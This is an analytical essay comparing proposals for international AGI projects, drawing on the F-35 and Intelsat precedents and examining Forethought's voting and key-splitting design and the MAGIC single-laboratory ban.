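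The chip supply chain depends heavily on America's allies. ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, is Dutch, and other important suppliers are Japanese or South Korean. TSMC planned to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan despite large American subsidies for factories in the United States. Britain and Canada have skilled AI researchers and long experience of sharing intelligence with Washington. Canada, France and Scandinavia have relatively cheap industrial electricity. Cheap electricity would matter less in Belfield's design, because the main clusters would be in the United States, although licensed organisations could use it to run models in their own countries.

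Belfield also thinks involving allies would improve the project's decisions. He contrasts the partnership with the Manhattan Project, whose funding the US government hid from the vice president and Congress. He goes slightly too far in saying that allies had no part in the Manhattan Project's decisions, since the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over use of the bomb. But his main point is plausible. An expensive public project in several democracies would attract debate in each country, and the project's leaders would have to show evidence to people outside their own chain of command. That could make it harder for one person to take a reckless decision or use AI against democracy at home.

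China might fear that an American president would secretly use a powerful AI system to launch a surprise attack on it. Belfield argues that a joint project would reduce this fear, because a president would struggle to persuade allies and companies to support such an attack without the plan leaking. The partnership would also have to tell its members when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and could pass some of this information to China.

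These arguments are hard to reconcile with his answer on who decides. If Washington controls the clusters and needs nobody's consent, a president doesn't have to persuade the allies of anything. Allies would probably learn about a new training run because they would help pay for it, but they might never learn that the US military was using the finished model to plan an attack. Consultation therefore offers some protection against secret development but very little against secret use, which an adversary would fear most.

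### How the Joint Strike Fighter treated its partners

The Joint Strike Fighter shows what allies can get from a project that the United States leads and mostly pays for. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts the cost of the main development phase at about $33 billion. The United States paid 86.3%, and eight partners, grouped into three tiers by contribution, paid the rest.

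| Tier | Partner | Payment for development | Share of cost | Staff in the programme office | Permitted use of technical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | Britain | $2,056 million | 6.2% | 10 | Work on any version of the aircraft |
| Level II | Italy | $1,028 million | 3.1% | 5 | Work on two of the three versions |
| Level II | Netherlands | $800 million | 2.4% | 3 | Work on one version and on the older F-16 |
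| Level III | Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark, Canada | $100–175 million each | 0.3–0.5% each | 1 each | The joint development phase only |

All the partners would receive aircraft before later foreign customers, and could earn a share of the fees on sales to those customers. Britain also helped set the requirements and choose the main contractor, while the Level III countries had no direct vote on requirements. So the top tier had more formal influence than Belfield expects AI allies to have.

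Partners also had some protection against rising costs. The estimate for the development phase rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion, and the United States did not require partners to pay any of the increase. This favoured the allies, but it should make Washington cautious about relying on cost-sharing. Technical cooperation was slow. American companies had needed more than 400 export authorisations and amendments in the previous phase, and expected to need over 1,000 in this one. An AI project whose researchers needed a licence for every important exchange would probably fall behind its competitors.

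Belfield says the F-35 programme's initial research and development cost $400 billion, about as much as a very large AI cluster. That figure is far too high for development alone and looks more like an estimate for buying the whole fleet. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon now expects to spend about $536.3 billion to acquire all its planned F-35s and just under $2 trillion over the programme's lifetime. Research and development is only part of the acquisition cost, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More* explains.

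F-35 partners pooled only about $4.5 billion for the main development phase, and most of their later spending buys aircraft. An AI partnership would need hundreds of billions of dollars before it had a model to offer, so the F-35 is weak evidence that allies would pay that much up front.

Belfield admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending, and these problems have continued. In September 2025, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reported that the current upgrade was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late. An AI project delayed that long would miss several generations of chips.

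The worst dispute with an ally was over Britain's demand for access to the F-35's source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers need to change how the aircraft works. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010) describes the dispute from the British side. In 2005 the House of Commons Defence Committee said Britain must be able to maintain and upgrade the aircraft independently, and questioned whether it should stay in the programme otherwise. Tony Blair thought he had settled the matter with George W. Bush in May 2006, but the dispute continued. That December the committee demanded an answer by the end of the year and told the British government to prepare a "plan B" if none came.

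The two governments reached an agreement in 2006, but in November 2009 a US official said that America would not release the source code to any partner, even Britain, as Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* records. A central facility would write the updates and send them to everyone who flew the aircraft. Britain's defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage. Although the United States refused to share the most sensitive technology with its closest ally, routine cooperation was much smoother. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.8% of licences for US-British defence transactions were approved.

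Even so, an F-35 partner has more independence than an AI partner with only remote access. It has the aircraft on its own airfields and can keep flying them for some time after a dispute with the United States. An ally with only remote access would lose the use of the AI as soon as the operator blocked it. The licensed national copies in Belfield's plan would be closer to the F-35 arrangement, especially if the partnership controlled all the important updates.

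### Could allies threaten to build their own?

Belfield argues that the United States would have to take allies seriously because they could start a project without it. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which might provide the initial funding. Withholding these resources from the United States would slow an American project and might make the allies' own project competitive.

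Belfield has serious doubts about this threat. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for protection against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw that protection, they would have to defend themselves or rely on Britain and France to extend their nuclear deterrents to Asia, and he finds both doubtful. He calls a separate project "very much a second-best alternative" and thinks allies would strongly prefer to join an American one. Using the threat would also hurt the allies, because slowing the United States would help China catch up.

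The F-35 dispute supports a modest version of his claim. Britain's complaints reached the president and produced an agreement, so the risk of losing a major partner evidently had some influence. But Britain had planned its new aircraft carriers around the F-35, which made leaving very expensive, and the agreement did not prevent the refusal in 2009. Washington could also remove a partner, as it did in 2019 when it expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air-defence system. By December 2024, the Congressional Research Service counted seven cost-sharing allies in *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

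Allies can sometimes build a real alternative, but it takes a long time and may fail. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter together and expect it in 2035. In June 2026, France and Germany cancelled the fighter at the centre of their joint programme. In AI, the European laboratory EFAI has started with a little over 1% of the €100 billion that Belfield mentions. A larger project without the United States is so far too hypothetical to worry Washington, whether or not it could work.

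Allies probably have more leverage from supplying things that the United States cannot quickly replace. The Netherlands, for example, could bargain over chipmaking machines without promising to build a competing frontier model. This leverage would also last longer than leverage from money, because a cluster needs new chips every generation, while an ally that has already paid for an American data centre cannot withdraw its share. An ally contributing mainly cash would do well to settle its access rights before the first payment.

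### Would allies let in spies?

The United States might also exclude allies because every additional country creates more opportunities for theft or sabotage. Klaus Fuchs, for example, a German refugee who became a British citizen, joined the Manhattan Project with a team of British scientists and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield thinks Fuchs may have been the most important spy in the project.

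Belfield replies that a purely national atomic project wouldn't have been secure either, since several other atomic spies were American, including Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The United States also shares highly sensitive intelligence with its NATO allies, and even more with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These governments have persuaded Washington over decades that they can protect secrets. In the AI partnership, they would have to do so again under strict common rules, with American agencies guarding the clusters.

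Strict security would be hard on the researchers. Belfield describes government facilities where people work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, and need permission to attend conferences abroad. Security officers ask about their finances, sex lives and drug use, and may reject people with close relatives in hostile countries. He expects such rules to slow research and make it harder to recruit and keep staff. AI companies employ many foreigners, so strict citizenship requirements could exclude some of the talent the partnership is meant to pool. He also warns that secrecy can prevent people from questioning bad assumptions, as it did when Americans wrongly feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

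His precautions seem enough to keep the extra risk from allies fairly small during training, if the weights stay in the United States and few foreigners can reach them. He still considers a national project more secure than an allied one, which seems right. But his reply addresses much less of the risk once the partnership sends copies of the weights to licensed organisations abroad. American guards wouldn't control those buildings, and one careless licensee could let the model be stolen despite everyone else's precautions. The members could reduce this risk by sharing only older or less capable models, but an ally would then depend on the United States for the newest ones.

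## An AGI organisation modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes an AGI organisation modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The plan would give allies votes, which Belfield's partnership probably wouldn't. The United States held most of the votes in Intelsat at first, but it needed other members' support for important decisions and later gave up its majority. The paper presents Intelsat as an alternative to the usual models, CERN and the Manhattan Project, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

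### Why the United States shared its satellites

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite system, and he announced both to Congress in May. The United States already led in communications satellites, so it could expect a fairly quick victory. Washington also wanted to offer satellite links to developing countries before the Soviet Union did, in the hope of spreading American culture and keeping those countries from communism.

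If the government did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably build a network first. AT&T planned to use medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in an American law journal, explains that three of these, about 22,300 miles up, can cover almost everything outside the polar regions.

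In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with some government influence, to set up the system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies got half of Comsat's shares and the public got the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

The United States needed its partners' cooperation but not their money. In June 1964 Comsat sold ten million shares at $20 each, according to the COMSAT Oral History Project's *Interview with Carl Reber* (1984). That raised $200 million before fees, which matched the estimated cost of the whole system. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. But the system needed ground stations, which those countries had to build or let Americans build, and each country had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. Imposing a system on everyone would also have been poor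 propaganda for the United States.

Forethought concludes that the United States chose a joint project because satellites were strategically important. That seems right for satellites, but much of what the US government wanted was goodwill, which it could only get by sharing. A government that expected AGI to bring military dominance would have less reason to share it.

### Ownership and votes in 1964

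The United States negotiated with a small group of countries rather than through the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delays and a demand for one vote per country. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, and the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. The governments signed interim agreements in August 1964, only two years after Congress had created Comsat.

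The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a quota that determined how much it paid, what share of the satellites it owned and how many votes it had. Quotas were based on estimates of long-distance telephone traffic. Calls within a country counted if they covered more than 2,000 kilometres, which increased the American quota because of calls to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico. In return, members got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to all the inventions and technical data.

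Forethought gives the original American quota as 60.1%. The 1965 *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* lists 61.0%, and its figures for all 19 original members add up to exactly 100%. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Canada, Australia and Japan 8.5% together. The higher American figure also fits the agreement better. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% in total, and the original members' quotas would shrink in proportion, so the United States would keep at least 83% of its original quota. That minimum is a 50.6% majority if the original quota was 61.0%, but only 49.9% if it was 60.1%.

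The committee that governed Intelsat had to try to agree unanimously, and usually did. Otherwise, a majority vote settled routine matters, so the United States could decide them alone. But on fourteen subjects, including budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. The United States therefore needed some European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 votes. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin for some of these decisions fell to 8.5. The United States could then approve a launch with the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, without European support.

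Comsat managed the system under the committee's general policies and hired other companies to build the satellites. Contracts went to the best offer. When offers were about equally good, the committee and Comsat tried to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. A member could leave on three months' notice but had to pay its debts and a share of the future costs of contracts Intelsat had already signed.

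### How US control ended

The other governments accepted American control partly because the agreement was temporary. It required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger position in the second negotiation, so the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

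The governments hoped to have the permanent agreement in force by January 1970. Talks began in February 1969, and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia helped produce a text in 1971. The agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% however much the United States used the system, and it transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat over a period ending in 1979. It also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and a procedure for approving separate regional systems.

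The United States could have prevented this. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), the new terms took effect only after two-thirds of the interim members, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, had joined. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so the terms could not take effect without it. It accepted the loss of long-term influence in exchange for speed and early control, which had let it make the decisions it cared about most, especially the choice of satellite.

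Intelsat did what its founders wanted. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, two years later than planned but in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Intelsat had a near-monopoly for more than a decade, helped by American control of the rockets. In 1965 the US government banned launches of other organisations' communications satellites from the United States, and Europe didn't have its own launcher until 1979.

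Intelsat faced competition from national satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to court developing countries with satellite links. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### Nine founders and an American majority

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a Forethought research note, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) bases a design for an AGI organisation on this history. He expects many of the details to be wrong and made them concrete so that others could criticise them.

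The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. Ideally, the eight allies would form a coalition before approaching the United States, because they could bargain harder together.

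MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to chipmaking, to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, and might get cheaper shares in exchange for providing chip factories. China could also join later, but MacAskill doesn't propose it as a founder because he presumes that the United States would refuse.

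Forethought divides ownership as follows.

| Owner | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries yes, companies and individuals no |

Countries would share half of the 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9%. The organisation would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs.

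A board of governors would represent every country that had provided more than 1% of the investment. The eight allied founders would average just under 1.9% each, but MacAskill doesn't say how they would divide their 15%. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well below 1% and have no seat.

The founders would pay in proportion to their shares. MacAskill thinks that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the organisation raised that sum by selling shares at a single price and gave away the reserved 10%, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other founders $167 billion and later investors $256 billion.

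The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would own the resulting models and all other intellectual property. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would put the project far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments, and it would make companies want the work. Governments could help by promising to buy huge numbers of chips in advance, commissioning power plants and relaxing environmental and planning rules. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he expects most safety research to happen once AI systems can do it, so he cares more about having time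 to pause then than about delaying now. His plan depends on the project actually pausing, and if its members disagree about a pause after it has built the largest models in history, it will have made the problem worse.

### Who could train models, and what outsiders would get

The plan's appendix contains a draft treaty in plain English. Under it, member countries would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 50 times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. The organisation could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

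These rules are somewhat looser than a ban on all outside training. MacAskill's main worry is an intelligence explosion, so he wants to restrict AI that can do AI research while encouraging uses such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Another note in Forethought's series makes this case but leaves open whether it is technically feasible to separate AI research ability from those other uses. That might be very hard for a general-purpose model, since one that is excellent at programming and mathematics would presumably be useful to AI researchers whatever its developer intended.

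Countries that didn't join could be "in good standing" if they trained nothing above the threshold without permission and didn't attack members. They would get cheap but restricted remote access to some models, a share of the profits and the right to trade in products developed by AI. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade, which would be close to a complete embargo if AI ends up doing most economically useful work.

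The draft lists the right to buy frontier chips (Nvidia's H100 or better) only as a benefit of full membership. A country could therefore obey every rule and still be unable to run advanced AI on its own machines. It would depend on remote access that the members could restrict or end, a serious drawback for countries worried about a repeat of the American cut-off in June 2026.

Forethought also requires that the models be secure against theft, even by a state, and that nobody should realistically be able to alter them into something unsafe. That would probably rule out publishing the weights of a powerful model. Members could still vote to publish weights, however, so the draft needs to make clear which rule takes precedence.

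### Could the United States outvote everyone?

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would hold 52% of the vote, so it could make them alone. MacAskill intends this because he wants the project to act quickly and thinks the United States wouldn't join on weaker terms.

The draft treaty reserves nine kinds of decision for a two-thirds majority:

- choosing the company that develops the AI
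- limiting what values and loyalties the AI may have
- deploying a model
- releasing its weights
- transferring intellectual property to companies
- refusing a new member
- judging whether a country is in good standing
- enforcing the agreements
- amending the treaty

If every share carried a vote, these rules would restrain the United States. It would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, and the eight other founders together would hold 15. If one medium-sized founder withheld its support, the United States would need votes from the later members or the countries in good standing.

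But companies and individuals can't vote, so every share they buy reduces the total number of votes and raises the American percentage. The reserved 10% may not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and offers non-members in good standing only a share of the profits. The American share of the vote could therefore vary a lot.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | US share of votes | Two-thirds without any ally? |
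|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52 of 100, or 52% | No |
| Countries | No | 52 of 90, or 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 52 of 67, or 77.6% | Yes |

The same problem could exist on the first day. Unsold shares presumably don't vote, so before anyone bought part of the 23%, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes, or 77.6% if the reserved 10% didn't vote either. It would lose its two-thirds majority once other countries bought more than 1 percentage point of equity in the first case, or more than 11 points in the second.

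With two-thirds of the votes, the United States could deploy a model, release its weights or declare another country in bad standing without any ally's agreement. It could also amend the treaty alone, and so weaken or remove any of the treaty's protections.

The result is very different if the threshold means two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% and the reserved 10% had no votes. The nine founders would hold 67% of the equity and need 66.7%, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block every major decision. The draft calls for a two-thirds "vote share", which fits the first interpretation better, but a real treaty would have to specify which one applies.

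MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a rule that solves most of the problem by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would then need the support of five other founders, however large its share of the vote, and any four of them could block it. The allies still couldn't pass anything without the United States, because together they would hold less than two-thirds of the votes.

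The voting clause in the draft treaty omits this rule, and the draft also leaves out the kill switches and the plan to divide the weights among the founders. All three are protections against the United States, and adopting the appendix as written would remove them. The omissions are probably an oversight, since the appendix is supposed to spell out the same plan in more detail. In the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, one footnote explains the 52% as the least influence that Washington would probably accept, but none defines who counts towards the two-thirds.

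Intelsat's original rule avoided the difficulty by requiring a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member, so the United States would have needed partners even if its share had grown. A similar margin in the AGI treaty would have the same effect no matter who bought the shares.

A more basic limit on allied influence is that the draft doesn't require a two-thirds vote for some very important decisions, including starting or pausing a training run, approving a large run outside the project and changing the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold. These appear to be ordinary decisions, so the United States could let an American company train its own frontier model over every ally's objection. Members would adopt a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy might cover some of these decisions, but MacAskill leaves its contents open.

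### Splitting the key to the model

Voting rules would do little to constrain a member that could take the model for itself. MacAskill therefore wants to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, if technically feasible, so that nobody can decrypt them unless six of the nine agree. A footnote in Forethought suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing.

Suppose, for example, that three people want to protect the number 5 so that any two of them can recover it but one alone can't. They take a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5 and pick its slope at random, say 3. The line's height is 8 at position 1, 11 at position 2 and 14 at position 3, and each person gets one of these points. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one person alone can't work out the secret. Any two people can draw the only line through both of their points and follow it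 back to 5.

To require six of the nine members to cooperate, the founders would use a curve that takes six points to determine and give each member one point. Computers do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which ensures that even five members working together learn nothing. The weights form an enormous file, so engineers would probably encrypt it with a short key and split only the key.

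This arrangement gives each founder the same power to unlock the weights, although their votes are very unequal. Any six of the nine founders could unlock them, so the United States would need at least five partners, and six of its allies could do it without the United States. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 exclude the United States. So although the allies couldn't win a vote to release a model, six of them could release it anyway if they had the encrypted file.

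The United States would probably object to that. The founders could give it one key and split a second among the other eight, so that unlocking the model required the American key and shares from any five of the others. The United States would then have a veto over the weights, as it does over major decisions, and the allies would keep their veto.

Someone still has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a host government might then copy them from its own data centres. This is partly why Forethought wants the kill switches. It suspects that the United States would reject them and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

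### Why would Washington agree?

Forethought admits that its plan would let the United States entrench its dominance in AI, and presents this as a reason for Washington to join. The United States would also benefit from working with allies, for example through shared costs and foreign talent. MacAskill adds that American researchers who wouldn't work on a purely national project might accept an international one and its strict security, especially if they disliked the president. The allies could also promise to sell their most advanced chips only to the project.

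He also considers what the allies could threaten if the United States refused. Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold processors or chipmaking machines, or sell them to China. Any ally could forbid its citizens to work on American AI projects or close its market to American AI. The allies could start their own AGI programme, then threaten to cut corners on safety or sell the weights to China. They could also buy as many chips as possible and offer them only to an international project. At the extreme, some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

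MacAskill acknowledges that most of these threats sound implausible today. He argues that governments would behave very differently if they thought that AGI was close and that another country's AGI could leave them powerless. Because his plan leaves Washington in charge of most decisions, he thinks the threats might not need to be very credible. He says this was also true when Intelsat began.

Intelsat's history gives limited support to the argument that allies could pressure the United States into sharing AGI. The United States committed itself to an international satellite system before it consulted its partners, and Europe could not credibly threaten to build a rival. Intelsat therefore shows that Washington may share a technology without much pressure, but not that pressure would work if Washington preferred to keep it. Some of the threats would also undermine the project. For example,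 a coalition that had just offered to sell model weights to China would struggle to persuade the United States to put half the data centres on its members' territory.

The allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. Comsat didn't depend on foreign technology, while American AI developers need Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. Forethought thinks this could make a joint project more attractive to the United States but also slow the negotiations, because the Europeans' weak bargaining position was one reason Intelsat came together quickly. It also expects the huge potential profits to make compromise easier, since even a small share would be worth having.

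Other differences make an agreement harder. In the 1960s the US government controlled the rockets and had developed much of the satellite technology, while private companies now own almost all the advanced AI chips. AGI would also be more useful to armies than Intelsat's satellites were, and American export controls made it hard even for Intelsat to get technical information about military satellites. Forethought proposes limiting full technical access to a few trusted members, perhaps only the Five Eyes, and hopes that AI could help to check that nobody uses the models for military purposes.

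MacAskill thinks a lot depends on how much American leaders expect AI to matter. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost may be the best argument for joining. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will give up much more for control, and other countries will be more willing to carry out extreme threats. He thinks the project is more likely to happen in the second case, but that the first case is more likely.

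### Objections and second thoughts

A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected in an online discussion that a project with many countries might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. One of its authors replied that some spread might be good because it would keep any one group from having too much power. To limit spread beyond that, the project could admit few members, require strict security from its contractors and give members only encrypted pieces of the model weights. Member countries would also have less reason to build and publish their own models.

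These measures would help, but they would also remove much of what made Intelsat attractive. European governments joined largely to get access to American technology, and Intelsat shared all its technical information with them. An AGI project that did the same would greatly increase the risk of theft. If it didn't, its members would get profits, votes and perhaps a piece of a key, but the knowledge of how to build AGI would stay with the American contractors.

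Most of the world would have even less influence. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population and would own 67% of the project. MacAskill calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to a single country deciding everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* that selling shares in AI companies to investors around the world would be more inclusive and more practical than copying Intelsat.

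Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary. Its *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could gradually turn into a world government, so the project's founders should set a time limit and negotiate permanent arrangements later. The draft treaty requires those arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

The definition of AGI affects when the five years begin. The draft uses the same demanding definition as the rest of the plan, while the definition in Forethought's report on Intelsat covered only cognitive tasks and had no cost requirement. An AI system could be extremely powerful for years before it met the stricter definition. An expert committee would settle any dispute about the date, but MacAskill doesn't say who would appoint it. Appointing the committee isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States might be able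 to choose the experts.

He also doesn't say what would happen if the members missed the deadline. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so every delay prolonged American control. Washington eventually gave way on satellites when its lead was shrinking and it had already got most of what it wanted. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to give up influence over AGI if its lead grows. Unless the treaty specifies new voting shares that take effect when the deadline passes, the allies would again depend on American goodwill.

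MacAskill himself has become less sure that an international AGI project is a good idea. In a footnote in Forethought, he says he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted. AI systems might then improve their own algorithms without progress becoming extremely fast, unless they also had many more chips. He also thinks it more likely that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons, since customers want AI that does what they ask. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because regulators would have more time to respond to problems and competing companies would have less need for the extra time that the project is supposed to provide.

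## A single laboratory with a ban on all others

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one international laboratory develop advanced AI and that advanced development anywhere else be illegal. This is stricter than MacAskill's proposal, which would let companies train very large models outside his AGI organisation if they had permission, and Belfield's, which would leave outsiders short of chips.

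MAGIC's designers want it to be open to every country, not just an alliance, and suggest that the United States and China could lead it. But they make the plainest case for allowing only one laboratory, and an alliance that copied their design would run into problems that global membership is supposed to prevent.

### What the laboratory would do

Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing a finished model is too late, because a system could gain dangerous abilities during training, so somebody has to watch the training and be ready to stop it. They conclude that all advanced training must move into one facility. This goes further than their argument supports, since inspectors could also watch training inside several companies, much as Amodei's outside evaluators would. The case for a monopoly depends on the further claim that companies would keep racing even under inspection.

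The laboratory's main task would be to build AI safely rather than quickly. Researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. Once they had a provably safe model that matched existing ones, they would slowly make it more capable. If they couldn't prove it was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

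Safer designs might take a long time to develop. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial evidence for such designs and rely on what seems possible in theory. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that many people in AI development treat provably safe systems as intractable. Success could also be dangerous. If the laboratory found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, for example, anyone who learned the method could make a large model much more powerful. The laboratory would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

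For security, the computers would have no connection to the internet, and scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and risk prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the site in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

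Members would share the benefits in two stages. The laboratory would begin with narrow scientific tools like DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Discoveries such as new medicines cost little to share. Later, if the laboratory could control general-purpose systems, these might do a large part of the world's economic work, and members would divide the gains equitably.

Hausenloy and colleagues don't define "equitably", give no budget or voting rules, and don't say whether members would get copies of a model or only remote access. Any country could join the ban, but only a selected group of scientists would work on the most advanced research. A typical member would therefore give up the right to build advanced AI in return for greater safety and an unspecified share of the proceeds.

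### A ban measured in FLOP

The ban would have two thresholds. National authorities would closely monitor and audit training runs above the lower one and require reports on them. Runs above the higher one would be illegal outside MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting the higher threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a twentieth of Belfield's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill would require permission. Narrow systems that read medical scans or detect fraud could continue as before.

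Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger training runs, and would verify each other's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. That seems optimistic, because Google trains models in its own data centres, where no outside supplier could block its runs, and other developers could try to divide a run among several suppliers. In the longer term, members would also track advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

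A fixed limit on FLOP becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2026 would achieve as much as 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2023, which is more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. MAGIC would have to reduce its limit to about 4 × 10²² FLOP just to keep the ban equally strict. (A ban might slow this progress by preventing large experiments, but probably wouldn't end it.)

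Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall. Each reduction would bring more companies under the ban and require inspectors to look for smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

### Global membership, or only allies

Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility and the laws that the ban would need. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals with safer ones, while MAGIC would ban the current way of building AI before anyone had a safer replacement.

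*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a follow-up written for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, argues that the public would support strong measures. It cites a British poll in which 78% of respondents favoured a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. ControlAI, the campaign group where Miotti works, commissioned the poll, and a watchdog is a much milder idea than a worldwide monopoly. Such a monopoly would also break with precedent. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* observes that states almost never start with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. In civil aviation and nuclear safety, they began with narrow, practical measures to reduce risk and added to them.

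An agreement among allied democracies would be easier to reach, but it would bind only its members. If the United States joined, the ban would stop the leading companies while Chinese ones carried on. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. An allied MAGIC would have roughly that long to prove a GPT-4-level model safe and then improve it, before it had to abandon either its safety rule or its lead. Amodei hopes that tighter export controls might add another year or two, but that is still short for a research programme with no proven method. If the United States stayed out, the ban would apply to almost no developers at the frontier.

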